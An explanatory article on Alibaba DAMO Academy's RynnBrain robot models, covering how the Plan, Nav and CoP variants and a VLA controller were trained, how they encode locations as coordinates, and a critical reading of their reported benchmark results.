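# RynnBrain-Plan, RynnBrain-Nav and RynnBrain-CoP: how Alibaba adapted one robot model to planning, navigation and spatial reasoning

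## What are the three variants, and what model were they made from?

RynnBrain is a family of open AI models for robots that DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, released in February 2026. Its general-purpose base model takes in pictures or video from a robot's point of view, answers questions about them and marks places in them. DAMO's researchers made three variants from this base model, training each one further for one kind of task. RynnBrain-Plan breaks a job such as clearing a table into steps for a robot arm. RynnBrain-Nav follows written directions through a building. RynnBrain-CoP, short for "chain of point", works out in writing where the relevant things are before it marks a spot or draws a path. All three produce text, so another system has to move the robot.

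### The February 2026 release

DAMO Academy launched the family on Monday, 9 February 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Alibaba Launches RynnBrain*. The model card on the download site Hugging Face, Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain* (2026), dates the weights to 2 February. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and their upload may have come a week before the announcement. In a technical report dated 17 February, *RynnBrain*, Dang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the training and tests and license the model family under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the models, including commercially.

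Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba (阿里巴巴) DAMO Academy Releases RynnBrain Embodied AI Model*, reported seven open models at launch, which matches the list on the card:

- the base model RynnBrain, in sizes 2B, 8B and 30B-A3B
- RynnBrain-Plan, in sizes 8B and 30B-A3B
- RynnBrain-Nav, in size 8B
- RynnBrain-CoP, in size 8B

The B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns. The largest size is a mixture-of-experts model. It has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one piece of output (the A stands for "active"), so it needs less computation than its full size suggests. DAMO later added a 4B base model, listed on its *RynnBrain-4B* model card. Dang and colleagues also trained 2B and 30B-A3B navigation models for a comparison, but the list of published models includes only the 8B version.

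### Deciding and moving

RynnBrain is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video along with text and produces text. For example, a user can show it first-person video of a kitchen, ask where the steel container went, and be told it is on the table. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes images and an instruction, but it produces robot movements, usually as a short sequence of commands for an arm and its gripper.

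A low-level controller is whatever turns a step or a target into motion. It can be a VLA, or the software that balances a walking robot or steers a wheeled one. In one of DAMO's tests, it was a person with a hand-held gripper.

Dang and colleagues call RynnBrain a "brain", meaning the part of the system that interprets the scene and decides what should happen next, while the controller works out how to do it. They argue for this division on the basis of how models are trained. General VLMs have broad knowledge of objects and language, but little in their training ties it to physical space or motion. Models trained mainly on recorded robot actions gain motor skill but often lose the broad knowledge that came from large collections of pictures and text. A planner with broad knowledge can therefore hand single steps to a controller with motor skill.

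In this arrangement, the controller receives only the information in the planner's message, so "Pick up the bowl" is ambiguous if there are four bowls on the table. Dang and colleagues criticize earlier robot "brains" for planning in words alone, which they say leads to steps that do not fit the physical scene. RynnBrain addresses this with grounding, which ties a word or a step to coordinates in a particular image. The message then also marks which bowl to pick up.

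### The base model

Dang and colleagues further trained the 2B, 8B and 30B-A3B sizes of Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's general-purpose vision-language model. They started from the "Instruct" versions, which can already follow requests.

RynnBrain inherited its design, along with its weights, from Qwen3-VL. A vision encoder turns each image into visual tokens, and a small connecting network, the projector, converts these into a form the language model can use. The language model then writes the output one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a number. Video is entered as evenly spaced frames, each marked with its place in the order, and a still image is treated as a one-frame video. Because the two models share this design, the differences between them come almost entirely from training.

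The researchers call this stage pretraining, although it continues from a finished model. For each example it minimizes a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, V)

Here V is the images or video, and yᵢ is the i-th token of the correct answer. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on each correct token, given the visual input and the tokens before it. This is the usual way to train a language model, with visual input added. The researchers average the loss within each example first and then across examples, so that the processors don't have to exchange token counts. This also gives a short answer, such as one point on a door handle, the same weight as a long description.

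The training set in the report's table comes to 19.89 million samples, which group as follows.

| Kind of training data | Samples (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General image and video understanding | 4.80 | 24.1% |
| Cognition: objects, spatial relations, counting, reading text, first-person tasks | 7.67 | 38.6% |
| Localization: marking objects, areas, points to act on, movement paths and grasps | 7.26 | 36.5% |
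| Planning of manipulation | 0.16 | 0.8% |

Public datasets supplied much of this. For the rest, existing AI models usually produced a first version, which people checked or completed. For example, to make questions about objects, the older Alibaba model Qwen2.5-VL named the objects in indoor video, and two other programs located and tracked them. Qwen2.5-VL then wrote questions and answers, which people filtered down to 712,000 pairs. For questions about distance and size, software reconstructed rooms in 3D from ordinary video, and templates turned the measurements into questions with computed answers.

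Hand-labelled video was much scarcer. Annotators marked 6,000 video segments each for areas, points to act on, and movement paths. Movement paths also had 507,000 still-image samples, so the base model learned to draw paths mostly from single pictures, even though its developers present localization across long videos as one of its main strengths.

The counts are approximate. Elsewhere in the report, Dang and colleagues cite more than 20 million samples, and their figures for individual datasets do not always match the table. Samples for identifying points to act on total about 0.74 million in the text but 1.13 million in the table, and grasp samples total 1.3 million in the text but 1.00 million in the table.

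Planning still supplies only about one sample in 124. Those samples come from two public collections of robot recordings and one of DAMO's own. Each sample pairs a task with its current step, written in words and coordinates. The table has no row for navigation. The base model is mostly for looking and pointing, so any benefit it gives the planning and navigation variants has to come largely from those skills and from what Qwen3-VL could already do.

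In Alibaba's announcement, Liu wrote that RynnBrain sets the state of the art on major robot benchmarks and is competitive with Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 and Nvidia's Cosmos Reason 2. The technical report's tables include no Gemini Robotics model, but they show the 8B RynnBrain beating Cosmos Reason 2 on 19 of 20 robot-related tests. DAMO measured most of Cosmos Reason 2's scores itself.

The comparison with Qwen3-VL matters more for the variants because it isolates what they inherit from RynnBrain. The 8B base model scores higher than Qwen3-VL-8B on 18 of the same 20 tests. It scores 71.0 against 60.3 on VSI-Bench, which has questions about the layout of rooms in video, and 59.2 against 53.4 on RefSpatial-Bench, where a model must point to a place from a description.

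The three largest gains, of 25 to 29 points, are all on RynnBrain-Bench, which DAMO built from its own indoor videos with the same annotation process that produced part of the training data. Training on similar material gives the model an advantage there, so the public tests are a better guide to its improvement. On a test of questions about written text in first-person indoor video, the score drops from 38.9 to 31.6, even though the training data included a million samples on reading text.

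The 8B model kept most of its general ability. On eight ordinary tests of image and video understanding, it beats Qwen3-VL-8B on three, ties on one and falls behind on four. The biggest drop is 4.2 points, on questions about everyday photographs.

### How RynnBrain writes down a place

RynnBrain outputs every location as a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 1000. The first is the distance from the left edge of the image and the second is the distance from the top, so (500, 500) is the middle of any image. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, one horizontal unit is about two pixels.

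The number of points depends on what they represent. Two opposite corners define a box around an object. A set of points marks an area, such as a free spot on a table. A single affordance point shows where on an object a robot should act, such as a handle or switch. A trajectory traces a movement with up to ten points in order. The base model can also give the four corners of a tilted rectangle to show how a gripper should close on an object.

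Tags around the numbers identify which of these they are. In one example from the technical report, the instruction is to move black chopsticks from a container on the left to a metal rack on the right, and the answer reads:

`<trajectory><frame 2>, (258, 404), (306, 354), (413, 406), (501, 465)</trajectory>`

The path starts about a quarter of the way across the image, rises a little, and ends near the middle. RynnBrain-CoP produced this answer, but the base model learns the same format.

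The frame number is essential because a robot's camera moves, and the same four points in a frame from ten seconds later could land on a wall. For video, the model therefore has to choose a frame that shows the relevant object clearly and give the correct position within that frame. Users can also give the model coordinates as input. For example, a user can mark a box in frame 5 and ask what the object inside it is made of, without having to describe the object.

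RynnBrain predicts these numbers exactly as it predicts words, with no separate component for geometry. Dang and colleagues describe this as turning a continuous problem, such as where exactly a handle is, into a choice from a fixed list. Words and locations can therefore alternate freely in one sentence, which RynnBrain-Plan and RynnBrain-CoP both depend on. A drawback is that the training loss rewards probability on the correct number but doesn't take into account how far off a wrong number is. RynnBrain-CoP's later training partly makes up for this by using scores that do depend on distance. The coordinates also don't include depth, so the robot still has to find the spot in the room that matches the one in the picture.

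### Three ways of training it further

All three variants went through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired output. This stage used the same mathematics as the previous one but a narrower range of examples. RynnBrain-CoP then went through a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to the same request, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

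| Variant | Starting model | Further training | Input | Output | What carries the output out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-Plan | RynnBrain-8B or 30B-A3B | Supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred multi-turn dialogues | A task in words, camera images, and the steps so far | The next step as a sentence, with coordinates inside it | A person with a hand-held gripper, or a VLA on a robot arm |
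| RynnBrain-Nav | RynnBrain-8B | Supervised fine-tuning on routes from a simulator, then on routes the model itself travelled | Directions in words and the camera images so far | Move forward, turn left, turn right or stop | The simulator in the scored tests; a robot's own movement system in a real building |
| RynnBrain-CoP | RynnBrain-8B | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Video and an instruction | Written reasoning with coordinates, then a point, an area or a trajectory | Nothing in the scored tests, which compare the coordinates with human annotations |

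Each variant leaves a different amount of the work of moving to other software. RynnBrain-Plan outputs a whole action, such as picking up one fork, and the controller must work out much of how to do it. RynnBrain-Nav is closer to a VLA, since each output is a movement of fixed size, either 30 centimetres forward or a turn of 15 degrees. But the output is still a word, and the robot needs software to turn it into motion of its legs or wheels. RynnBrain-CoP leaves the most to other software, since it only marks where something should happen, and no machine acts on the mark in the published tests.

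The variants also differ in how much further training they received, with less for planning, which the base model had already seen, than for navigation, which it hadn't. Planning was at least a small part of the base model's training, and a few hundred dialogues were enough to make RynnBrain-Plan. RynnBrain-Nav took about 750,000 samples. The tasks are very different, so this pattern is only rough, but it is a reason not to treat the three variants as equal tests of the base model.

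### The fourth variant

The project page and Alibaba's announcement list three specialized models, but the technical report by Dang and colleagues includes a fourth, RynnBrain-VLA. It is a vision-language-action model built on the 2B base model, and DAMO used it as the low-level controller when testing RynnBrain-Plan on a robot arm.

DAMO does not appear to have released the weights for RynnBrain-VLA. The report states that all model checkpoints are public, but RynnBrain-VLA is missing from both the launch list of seven models and the later list of eight, which includes the 4B base model. *RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the report on the July 2026 update, describes a new RynnBrain-VLA and tests of it on three different robots. The model card, Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain1.1-9B*, also mentions the new model but lists only base models for download, at 2B, 9B and 122B-A10B.

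Those new base models are built from Qwen3.5, a successor to Qwen3-VL, and still use coordinates from 0 to 1000. They also predict a contact point and angle for the gripper, and the two smaller sizes predict 3D boxes. The update lists no new version of Plan, Nav or CoP, so the published variants still use the February base model. The RynnBrain-Plan download includes the planner but not the controller, which users have to supply.

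## How does RynnBrain-Plan break a task into steps, and how good are the steps?

RynnBrain-Plan plans one step at a time. It takes a goal, such as tidying a desk, and the camera images so far, and writes one sentence describing the next action. After a person or machine carries out that action, the model receives new images and writes the next sentence. In DAMO's main test of these sentences, a person carried out the actions. The 30B-A3B version completed about 84% of the sub-tasks on average, and the 8B version about 75%. Versions that DAMO trained without a record of earlier steps completed only about a quarter.

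### One sentence per step

Each sentence covers one sub-task, such as opening a door or picking up an object. The use of such small steps comes from earlier work on robots with two levels of control. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) used a high-level model to turn a user's request into short commands in words, and a VLA to carry out each command. Dang and colleagues used actions of this size as the units of their planning data. *Robix* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, in which a model sends small commands to a low-level controller and also talks with the user.

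RynnBrain-Plan adds boxes, affordance points and area points to the command. In one example from the technical report, the goal is to get a drink out of a fridge, and the second step begins:

`Pick up the <affordance> (870, 390) </affordance> of <object> (851, 358), (890, 601) </object>`

The sentence ends by assigning the step to the robot's left arm. The box, a tall, narrow rectangle near the right edge of the image, identifies the drink, which the sentence doesn't name. The affordance point is near the top of the box. In the previous step, the robot opens the fridge door by a marked point, and in the next, it puts the drink down at another.

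*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes a robot that accepts several kinds of command, from whole actions down to single movements of the gripper. Commands that include a position help most with unfamiliar objects, which the robot may not recognize by name. But the robot fails to follow commands so specific that they no longer resemble anything in its training. A planner that writes coordinates therefore needs a controller that has learned to use them.

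DAMO's planning prompt requires the model to answer with a single complete sentence, choose a frame, and insert whole-number coordinates between the right tags. It asks for two corners for an object but only one point for an affordance or an area, although the training data can hold several points for an area. One point is enough to show where a cup should go, but not how much free space there is around that spot.

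The base model had already been trained on this format through its planning samples, which also include the images leading up to the current step. For these samples, an in-house model at DAMO split long tasks into ordered sub-tasks, and people checked the result. The boxes and points came from annotations on randomly chosen frames.

RynnBrain-Plan's prompt allows the model to write only the step itself. The model can't write out intermediate reasoning first, as Robix does with chain-of-thought reasoning, or report whether the last step worked. *Reinforced Embodied Planning with Verifiable Reward for Real-World Robotic Manipulation*, a 2025 paper, describes a planner named RoboFarseer that produces a plan of several steps and also estimates whether the robot has finished the current one, so the system can move on by itself. Dang and colleagues describe no such estimate for RynnBrain-Plan,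 so something outside the model apparently has to decide when to ask for the next step.

### Earlier steps as memory

A picture of a half-tidied desk doesn't always show what remains to be done. The robot may have moved a red pen to the left in an earlier step, or the pen may have been there before the task began. The base model's planning data offers limited help in telling these cases apart, because each public sample is a single exchange with images but no written record of earlier steps.

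To make RynnBrain-Plan, DAMO fine-tuned the base model on dialogues with many turns. Each turn adds new images and one new step, and the earlier turns remain in the model's input. If Q is the goal, Vₖ the images in turn k and Mₖ the step for that turn, the model learns to predict each step with the probability

P(Mₖ | Q, V₁, M₁, V₂, M₂, …, Vₖ₋₁, Mₖ₋₁, Vₖ)

By the tenth turn, the input includes the model's nine earlier steps in words and coordinates. The model uses this output much as a chatbot uses the earlier messages in a conversation. Dang and colleagues call the history an explicit memory buffer, but the network has no new part to store it.

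In the dialogues, DAMO also marked coordinates only on the last frame of each turn, which is the newest picture of the scene, rather than on random frames as in the base model's training. Objects move during a task, so a box that fitted a cup three steps ago may now surround an empty patch of table.

The following illustration applies this format to the desk-tidying task from DAMO's test. The coordinates and the arrangement of the desk are invented, and each turn has one image. The instruction is to put thin pens in a holder, arrange the thick pens from left to right in the order red, black, and leave no trash on the desk. The first image shows one thin pen, two thick pens, a holder and a crumpled piece of paper. RynnBrain-Plan might begin with the thin pen:

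`Pick up the <affordance> <frame 0>: (312, 640) </affordance> of the <object> <frame 0>: (270, 610), (355, 668) </object> with the right arm.`

In the second turn, the new image shows the pen in the gripper, so the next sentence needs a destination:

`Place the <object> <frame 1>: (500, 300), (585, 360) </object> in the <area> <frame 1>: (780, 395) </area> with the right arm.`

The box has changed because the pen has moved, and the area point marks the opening of the holder. Suppose the third and fourth turns then pick up the red pen and put it down at (250, 720). In the fifth turn, the image shows a red pen on the left and a black pen near the middle. The history contains an instruction to put an object down at (250, 720), exactly where the red pen now lies, so the model has good evidence that this part of the job is finished. It can go on to the black pen:

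`Pick up the <affordance> <frame 4>: (610, 535) </affordance> of the <object> <frame 4>: (560, 510), (665, 560) </object> with the right arm.`

Without the history, the model would have to work out from the picture alone whether the red pen was in its final place. It might keep picking the pen up again.

The few hundred dialogues appear to be the expert demonstrations DAMO collected for its test, 100 for each of three tasks. Such a small set suggests that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to use a history, since it could already write steps. But Dang and colleagues don't compare different amounts of data, so it's unclear whether 30 demonstrations per task would have been enough or 1,000 much better.

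A weakness of this kind of memory is that it records the steps the model wrote, whether or not they succeeded. If a robot drops the red pen on the way, the history still contains an instruction to put it down on the left. The model then has to give more weight to the newest image than to the history it contradicts. Expert demonstrations probably contain few such conflicts, so fine-tuning may have given the model little practice in resolving them.

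### A person as the robot's hands

To test the planning separately from the robot's movements, DAMO had a person carry out each step with a hand-held gripper called a Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). Dang and colleagues treat this person as a fully reliable controller, so any failure should come from the plan.

DAMO's test shows how much planning limits the result when motor skill is as good as possible. *Hi Robot* includes the opposite test, in which an expert typed commands to the robot in place of the high-level model. This showed how much the robot's motor skill limits the result even with the best possible commands.

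The test has four tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. DAMO collected its demonstrations for three of them:

| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classification | Sort the fruit and put each type in a row | Also place the rows on either side of a mug | Also leave the fruit in a bowl where it is |
| Desk organization | Put thin pens in a holder, line up thick pens in the order red, black, and remove trash | Add a blue pen to the line, and remove used paper cups too | The same instruction as medium |
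| Distribute tableware | Set out tableware for three people | Also put each cup on the person's right | Do the same for four people |

DAMO left the fourth task, table bussing, out of fine-tuning to see whether the model could plan something new. In *Hi Robot*, table bussing means clearing a table by putting dishes and utensils in one bin and trash in another.

Dang and colleagues call table bussing "out-of-distribution", but only in the sense that it differs from the fine-tuning data. The base model had already learned from large public collections of robot recordings, and Dang and colleagues don't say whether those included people or robots clearing tables. Table bussing also uses the same basic actions as the other tasks, so the model has to work out a new goal using familiar kinds of movement.

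The score is task progress, the percentage of sub-tasks completed by the end of a trial. If a job has eight sub-tasks and the person completes six, the score is 75%. Dang and colleagues took this measure from *Hi Robot* too, and had trained annotators do the scoring. DAMO repeated each evaluation five times and averaged the results.

Task progress counts partial work, which is useful when a job has many steps, but it doesn't show how often the robot finishes the whole job. An average of 75% could mean that every trial left a quarter of the job unfinished, or that most trials were perfect and one or two went badly wrong. DAMO gives no success rate for this test, so readers can't tell which happened.

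The measure is also awkward for instructions about what not to do. In the hard version of object classification, the planner should leave the fruit in the bowl alone, but it isn't obvious how a count of completed sub-tasks would account for moving it. Scores do fall at that level, which may be because the annotators found a way to penalize forbidden moves or because the scene was harder.

Dang and colleagues say the test measures both the accuracy and the efficiency of planning, but they report only task progress. They don't count steps, so a planner that moved every cup twice before putting it in the right place could still score 100%.

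Having a person carry out the steps keeps clumsy grasps from lowering the planner's score, as intended, but it can also hide errors in the plan. If the plan gives a box that covers parts of two pens, a person who knows the goal can pick up the right one. Dang and colleagues don't describe how literally the operator followed the coordinates. They also didn't run the test with a version of RynnBrain-Plan that writes steps only in words, so the test doesn't show whether coordinates improve the plans.

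When a person carries out every step correctly, the written history that serves as the model's memory matches what happened on the table, and the planner rarely has to detect a failure or recover from one. The scores therefore describe planning under favourable conditions, and planning would be harder with a robot arm that sometimes drops things.

### The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL

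DAMO ran the same test with Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, and with Qwen3-VL 30B, from which it had built the larger RynnBrain. On the hard version of desk organization, both comparison models scored close to zero, while the larger version of RynnBrain-Plan, 30B-A3B, scored 75%. On hard table bussing, Qwen3-VL scored below 10%, Gemini about 60% and the larger RynnBrain-Plan 100%. Dang and colleagues say their larger model led in every setting except medium tableware.

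However, these models were not equally prepared for desk organization. RynnBrain-Plan was trained on 100 demonstrations of each task except table bussing, while Gemini and Qwen3-VL apparently had no task-specific preparation. The description of the test mentions no fine-tuning for either model and no worked examples in their prompts.

Dang and colleagues also don't say whether the comparison models received a history of earlier steps. They could have put one in the prompt without any fine-tuning, which is how the planner in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* gets its past observations and commands. If Gemini and Qwen3-VL had to plan every step without a history, their low scores on long tasks would reveal little about their ability to plan and would be weaker evidence for RynnBrain-Plan. The history matters a great deal, because RynnBrain-Plan's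 own score on the hard tasks also falls to zero when it is trained without one.

A specialized planner had beaten an untuned general model before. In *Hi Robot*, the system's own high-level model had, on average, more than 40% higher instruction accuracy than OpenAI's GPT-4o when both used the same low-level controller. RynnBrain-Plan would therefore probably have had some of its lead whatever base model DAMO had started from.

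The obvious control would be Qwen3-VL 30B fine-tuned on the same few hundred dialogues. DAMO reports comparisons of this kind for its navigation model and its robot-arm controller, but not for the planner. The planner's lead over Qwen3-VL therefore combines the effects of the training that turned Qwen3-VL into RynnBrain and the later fine-tuning on tasks with desks, fruit and tableware. The test doesn't measure how much each contributed.

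Table bussing is the fairest part of the comparison, since none of the models had demonstrations of it from DAMO. The larger RynnBrain-Plan does best by a wide margin, but the 8B version scores only 30% at the hard level, half of Gemini's result. Fine-tuning still taught RynnBrain-Plan the output format and how to follow a long task with a history, so the other models may have been at a disadvantage even here.

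### Training with and without the history

The best evidence in the test comes from comparing RynnBrain-Plan with versions trained only on single-turn examples. DAMO trained one such version of each size and ran all four models on all twelve settings. The scores below are average task progress, in percent.

| Task and level | 8B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn | 30B-A3B, single-turn | 30B-A3B, multi-turn |
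|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object classification, easy | 72 | 100 | 75 | 85 |
| Object classification, medium | 20 | 100 | 30 | 91 |
| Object classification, hard | 0 | 75 | 0 | 62 |
| Desk organization, easy | 60 | 100 | 58 | 84 |
| Desk organization, medium | 0 | 41 | 10 | 92 |
| Desk organization, hard | 0 | 55 | 0 | 75 |
| Distribute tableware, easy | 34 | 92 | 28 | 95 |
| Distribute tableware, medium | 0 | 61 | 0 | 62 |
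| Distribute tableware, hard | 0 | 78 | 0 | 75 |
| Table bussing, easy | 90 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Table bussing, medium | 0 | 71 | 0 | 90 |
| Table bussing, hard | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| **Average** | **23** | **75** | **25** | **84** |

Multi-turn training gives a higher score than single-turn training in all 24 comparisons, and it more than triples the average score for both model sizes. Each score comes from only five trials, but a difference this large and consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. Multi-turn training also matters far more than model size, since the two single-turn versions score almost the same even though one has nearly four times as many parameters as the other.

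At the medium and hard levels, 13 of the 16 single-turn scores are zero, and the other three are 10, 20 and 30. Dang and colleagues are therefore nearly right to conclude that the single-turn models can complete only easy tasks. On easy tasks, the models complete 90% and 95% of the sub-tasks in table bussing, more than 70% in object classification, and 34% and 28% in the tableware task. Dang and colleagues call this success "prohibitively low", but only the tableware scores fit that description.

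The single-turn models may score high on easy table bussing because they can see what remains to be done without remembering earlier steps. Once a plate is in the bin, it is no longer on the table. When setting out tableware, however, every item stays in view, and a fork that is already in place looks much like one that still has to move. This would explain why these models do best on the first task and worst on the second, but not why their table-bussing scores fall to zero at the medium level.

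The zeros are also odd because a planner needs no history at the start of a trial, when nothing has happened yet. Even without one, it should get at least the first step right some of the time, and a single completed sub-task in any of the five trials would bring the average above zero. Dang and colleagues attribute the failures to the model losing track of what it has done. That could explain a zero if the model kept undoing its own work, since the annotators score what is complete at the end of the trial. Alternatively, the single-turn models may have struggled with the longer instructions, or annotators may have stopped a trial after an early mistake. Examples of the failed trials would help settle this, but the report describes none.

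The report also doesn't specify whether the single-turn versions used the same demonstrations cut into separate steps, or how many images they received with each step. A single-turn sample can still include video of everything so far, as the base model's planning samples do. If these samples did, the comparison between the two kinds of training isolates the effect of the written record of steps. If they included only the current image, it measures the effect of having any history, and a benefit from that would be less surprising.

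### Does the larger planner do better?

The 30B-A3B model does better on average, by nine points. Dang and colleagues go further and write that it "consistently" achieves better task progress on the three tasks in its fine-tuning data. That may hold against Gemini and Qwen3-VL, but not against DAMO's own 8B model, which scores higher in five of the twelve settings: all three levels of object classification, the easy desk task and the hard tableware task. The larger model scores higher in six, and they tie in one.

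Averaging the three levels shows where the difference comes from:

| Task | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Object classification | 92 | 79 |
| Desk organization | 65 | 84 |
| Distribute tableware | 77 | 77 |
| Table bussing | 67 | 97 |

The two models average nearly the same over the three tasks with demonstrations, at 78% and 80%. About four-fifths of the larger model's overall lead comes from table bussing, and most of that from the hard level, where it scores 100% and the smaller model scores 30%. Dang and colleagues interpret this as an "emergent capacity" of the larger model to handle complex instructions it hasn't seen before. The gap is big enough to take seriously, and better generalization would be useful even without better results on familiar tasks. But the evidence comes from a single new task, with five trials at each level, and it would take several new tasks to establish the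 general change in ability that "emergent" implies.

With so few trials, many of the smaller differences mean very little. One completely failed trial can lower an average by 20 points, so the gap between 78% and 75% on hard tableware doesn't show which model is better. A perfect score can also overstate how reliable a planner is. One that finishes the whole job in four out of five attempts would still get five perfect trials in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). DAMO doesn't report how much results varied between trials, which would have made these differences easier to judge.

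The difficulty levels are also only approximate. Averaged over the four tasks, scores fall from easy to medium to hard, going from 98% to 68% to 60% for the 8B model and from 91% to 84% to 78% for the larger one. Within single tasks, however, the hard score is higher than the medium score in four of the eight model-task pairs, including tableware for both models. The larger model also scores higher at the medium level than at the easy level on both fruit and desks.

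Chance probably explains some of this, and the design of the test may explain more. Dang and colleagues say that both the scene and the instruction become more complex at each level, but the medium and hard instructions for the desk are identical, so only the scene can make one harder than the other. On the tableware task, a percentage score may slightly favour the hard level. Setting places for four people takes more sub-tasks than for three, so one misplaced cup lowers the score less.

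## How do RynnBrain-Plan's steps become movements of a robot arm?

In DAMO's main test of RynnBrain-Plan, a person turned each of the planner's sentences into movement. On a robot arm, RynnBrain-VLA does this. It is a controller that DAMO made from the 2B base model, and it takes the planner's sentence and the camera images and outputs short runs of movement, one after another. In a grasping test, it succeeded in 23 of 30 trials. However, DAMO has published no success rate for the planner and the controller working together, and its larger robot tests of July 2026 appear not to have used a planner.

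### What the controller receives

In the desk-tidying illustration, RynnBrain-Plan's first sentence marked a thin pen with an affordance point and a box. An arm's motors can't use these coordinates, because they need new target positions many times a second.

RynnBrain-VLA receives the step as ordinary text inside a longer prompt. The template that Dang and colleagues print has these parts, in order:

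- under the heading "Instruction", the first frame of the task, followed by `Pick the <affordance> (x, y) </affordance> of the <object> (x₀, y₀), (x₁, y₁) </object>`
- under "Observation", the current images from three cameras
- under "State", the current state of the robot, such as the positions of its joints
- a closing question, which asks what action the robot should take

The controller gets the first frame along with the current ones because the planner's coordinates apply only to the picture it marked, which should be the one taken as the arm starts the step. The controller has to find the same pen in all of these pictures, even if the arm has since covered or nudged it.

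The two published prompts don't match exactly. The planner's prompt describes a robot with two arms and specifies a frame number with every set of coordinates. The controller's template has no frame number, and DAMO tested the controller on a Franka, a single arm common in research labs. DAMO presumably adapted the wording between the planner and the controller, and anyone who connects the downloadable planner to another controller will have to do something similar.

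DAMO chose the 2B model for its speed, and it is only slightly less accurate at pointing than the 8B model. On the public RefSpatial-Bench, the 2B base model scores 52.7, which is 6.5 points below the 8B model. On DAMO's own test of affordance points, it scores 89.4, one point below the 8B model.

### Action chunks

RynnBrain-VLA outputs an action chunk, a short series of consecutive commands. Each command is a list of numbers for the arm and gripper, such as the position each joint should reach a fraction of a second later. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then the model generates the next one using new camera images. A single sentence of the plan, such as one about picking up a pen, can take many chunks to carry out.

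Chunks help because a model with two billion parameters is too slow to compute every small command separately. The arm can carry out one chunk while the model computes the next. Chunks also make the motion smoother. If there are two good ways to reach around a cup, a model that picks each command separately might keep switching between them, while commands generated together usually belong to the same movement.

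However, the later commands in a chunk rely on old images. If the pen rolls away, the arm keeps reaching for its former position until a new chunk arrives. Longer chunks make the arm move more smoothly but react more slowly.

### Flow matching

The base model writes numbers as text, one token at a time. RynnBrain-VLA instead generates its chunks by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them all together over several rounds until they form a plausible movement.

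For training, the method takes a recorded chunk A from a human demonstration and a set of random numbers ε of the same size, and mixes them:

A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

The value of τ runs from 0, where the mixture is pure noise, to 1, where it is the recorded movement. The model receives the mixture, the value of τ and the prompt, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, which is A − ε. In its standard form, the loss is the squared error of that prediction:

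L = ‖v(A_τ, τ, prompt) − (A − ε)‖²

Here v is the model's prediction, and training averages the loss over many demonstrations, random starts and values of τ.

Suppose a recorded movement in the training data turns a joint by 4 degrees, and the random number is −2. Halfway between them, the mixture is 1, and the model should predict 6, the difference between −2 and 4. On the robot, the model has only a random number to start from, without a recorded answer. If it starts at −2, predicts 6 in each of ten rounds and adds a tenth of that each time, it ends at 4. In a real chunk, many numbers change at once, and the predictions change from round to round.

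People don't always demonstrate a task the same way. Suppose half the demonstrations pass to the left of a cup and half to the right. A model trained to predict a single movement directly, with the smallest squared error, will predict the average of the two routes, and the arm will hit the cup. A model trained with flow matching can learn both routes, because different random starts can lead to different movements.

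Unlike the loss for RynnBrain's text coordinates, the squared error also grows as a prediction gets further from the truth. The difference between missing by a millimetre and by ten centimetres matters for a gripper.

DAMO added just three small layers to the base model. They convert the noise, τ and the finished actions to and from the network's internal format. The rest of the network processes images, words and half-finished actions as one sequence. The actions come last, so the model can process the prompt once and reuse the result in every round. Dang and colleagues took this arrangement from π0, an earlier VLA from the US company Physical Intelligence.

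### The grasping test

To collect training data, people steered the Franka arm by remote control through six pick-and-place tasks with three objects. DAMO labelled each recording with its target object or placement location, in the same format as the planner's output. It then trained the model for 60,000 steps of 32 examples each, or about 1.9 million examples counting repeats. The recordings include only three objects, so most of the controller's ability to recognize things has to come from the base model.

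DAMO tested the controller in three scenes that Dang and colleagues call "complex, multi-objective", with ten trials in each. It ran the same test with two other controllers. One had the same design but started from Qwen3-VL. The other was a version of π0.5 that DAMO had fine-tuned; π0.5 is the successor to π0.

| Controller | Success rate | Successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-VLA | 0.77 | 23 |
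| Same design, built on Qwen3-VL | 0.60 | 18 |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 0.47 | 14 |

The comparison with Qwen3-VL is more informative because it shows what the controller gains from RynnBrain's training, but the lead is only five grasps. If the two controllers were equally good, a gap of five or more in either direction would occur by chance about 27% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts. For the nine-grasp lead over π0.5, the figure is about 3%. So there is fairly good evidence that RynnBrain-VLA did better than π0.5 in these scenes, but only weak evidence that RynnBrain was a better starting point than Qwen3-VL. The 77% comes from only 30 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%.

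A grasp can fail because the arm reaches for the wrong object, or because it reaches for the right one and doesn't get hold of it. The planner's coordinates mainly help with the first problem. The second depends more on motor skill, which the controller learned from the recordings. The overall success rate of 23 out of 30 doesn't show whether the seven failures came from poor pointing or a poor grip.

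RynnBrain's lead probably comes partly from choosing objects better, because so much of its training was about marking things in images. The base model also learned to predict grasps. At the 8B size, it scores 14.1 on VMRD-Grasp, a public test of this skill, compared with 7.1 for Qwen3-VL. RynnBrain could therefore have helped both with choosing the object and with grasping it.

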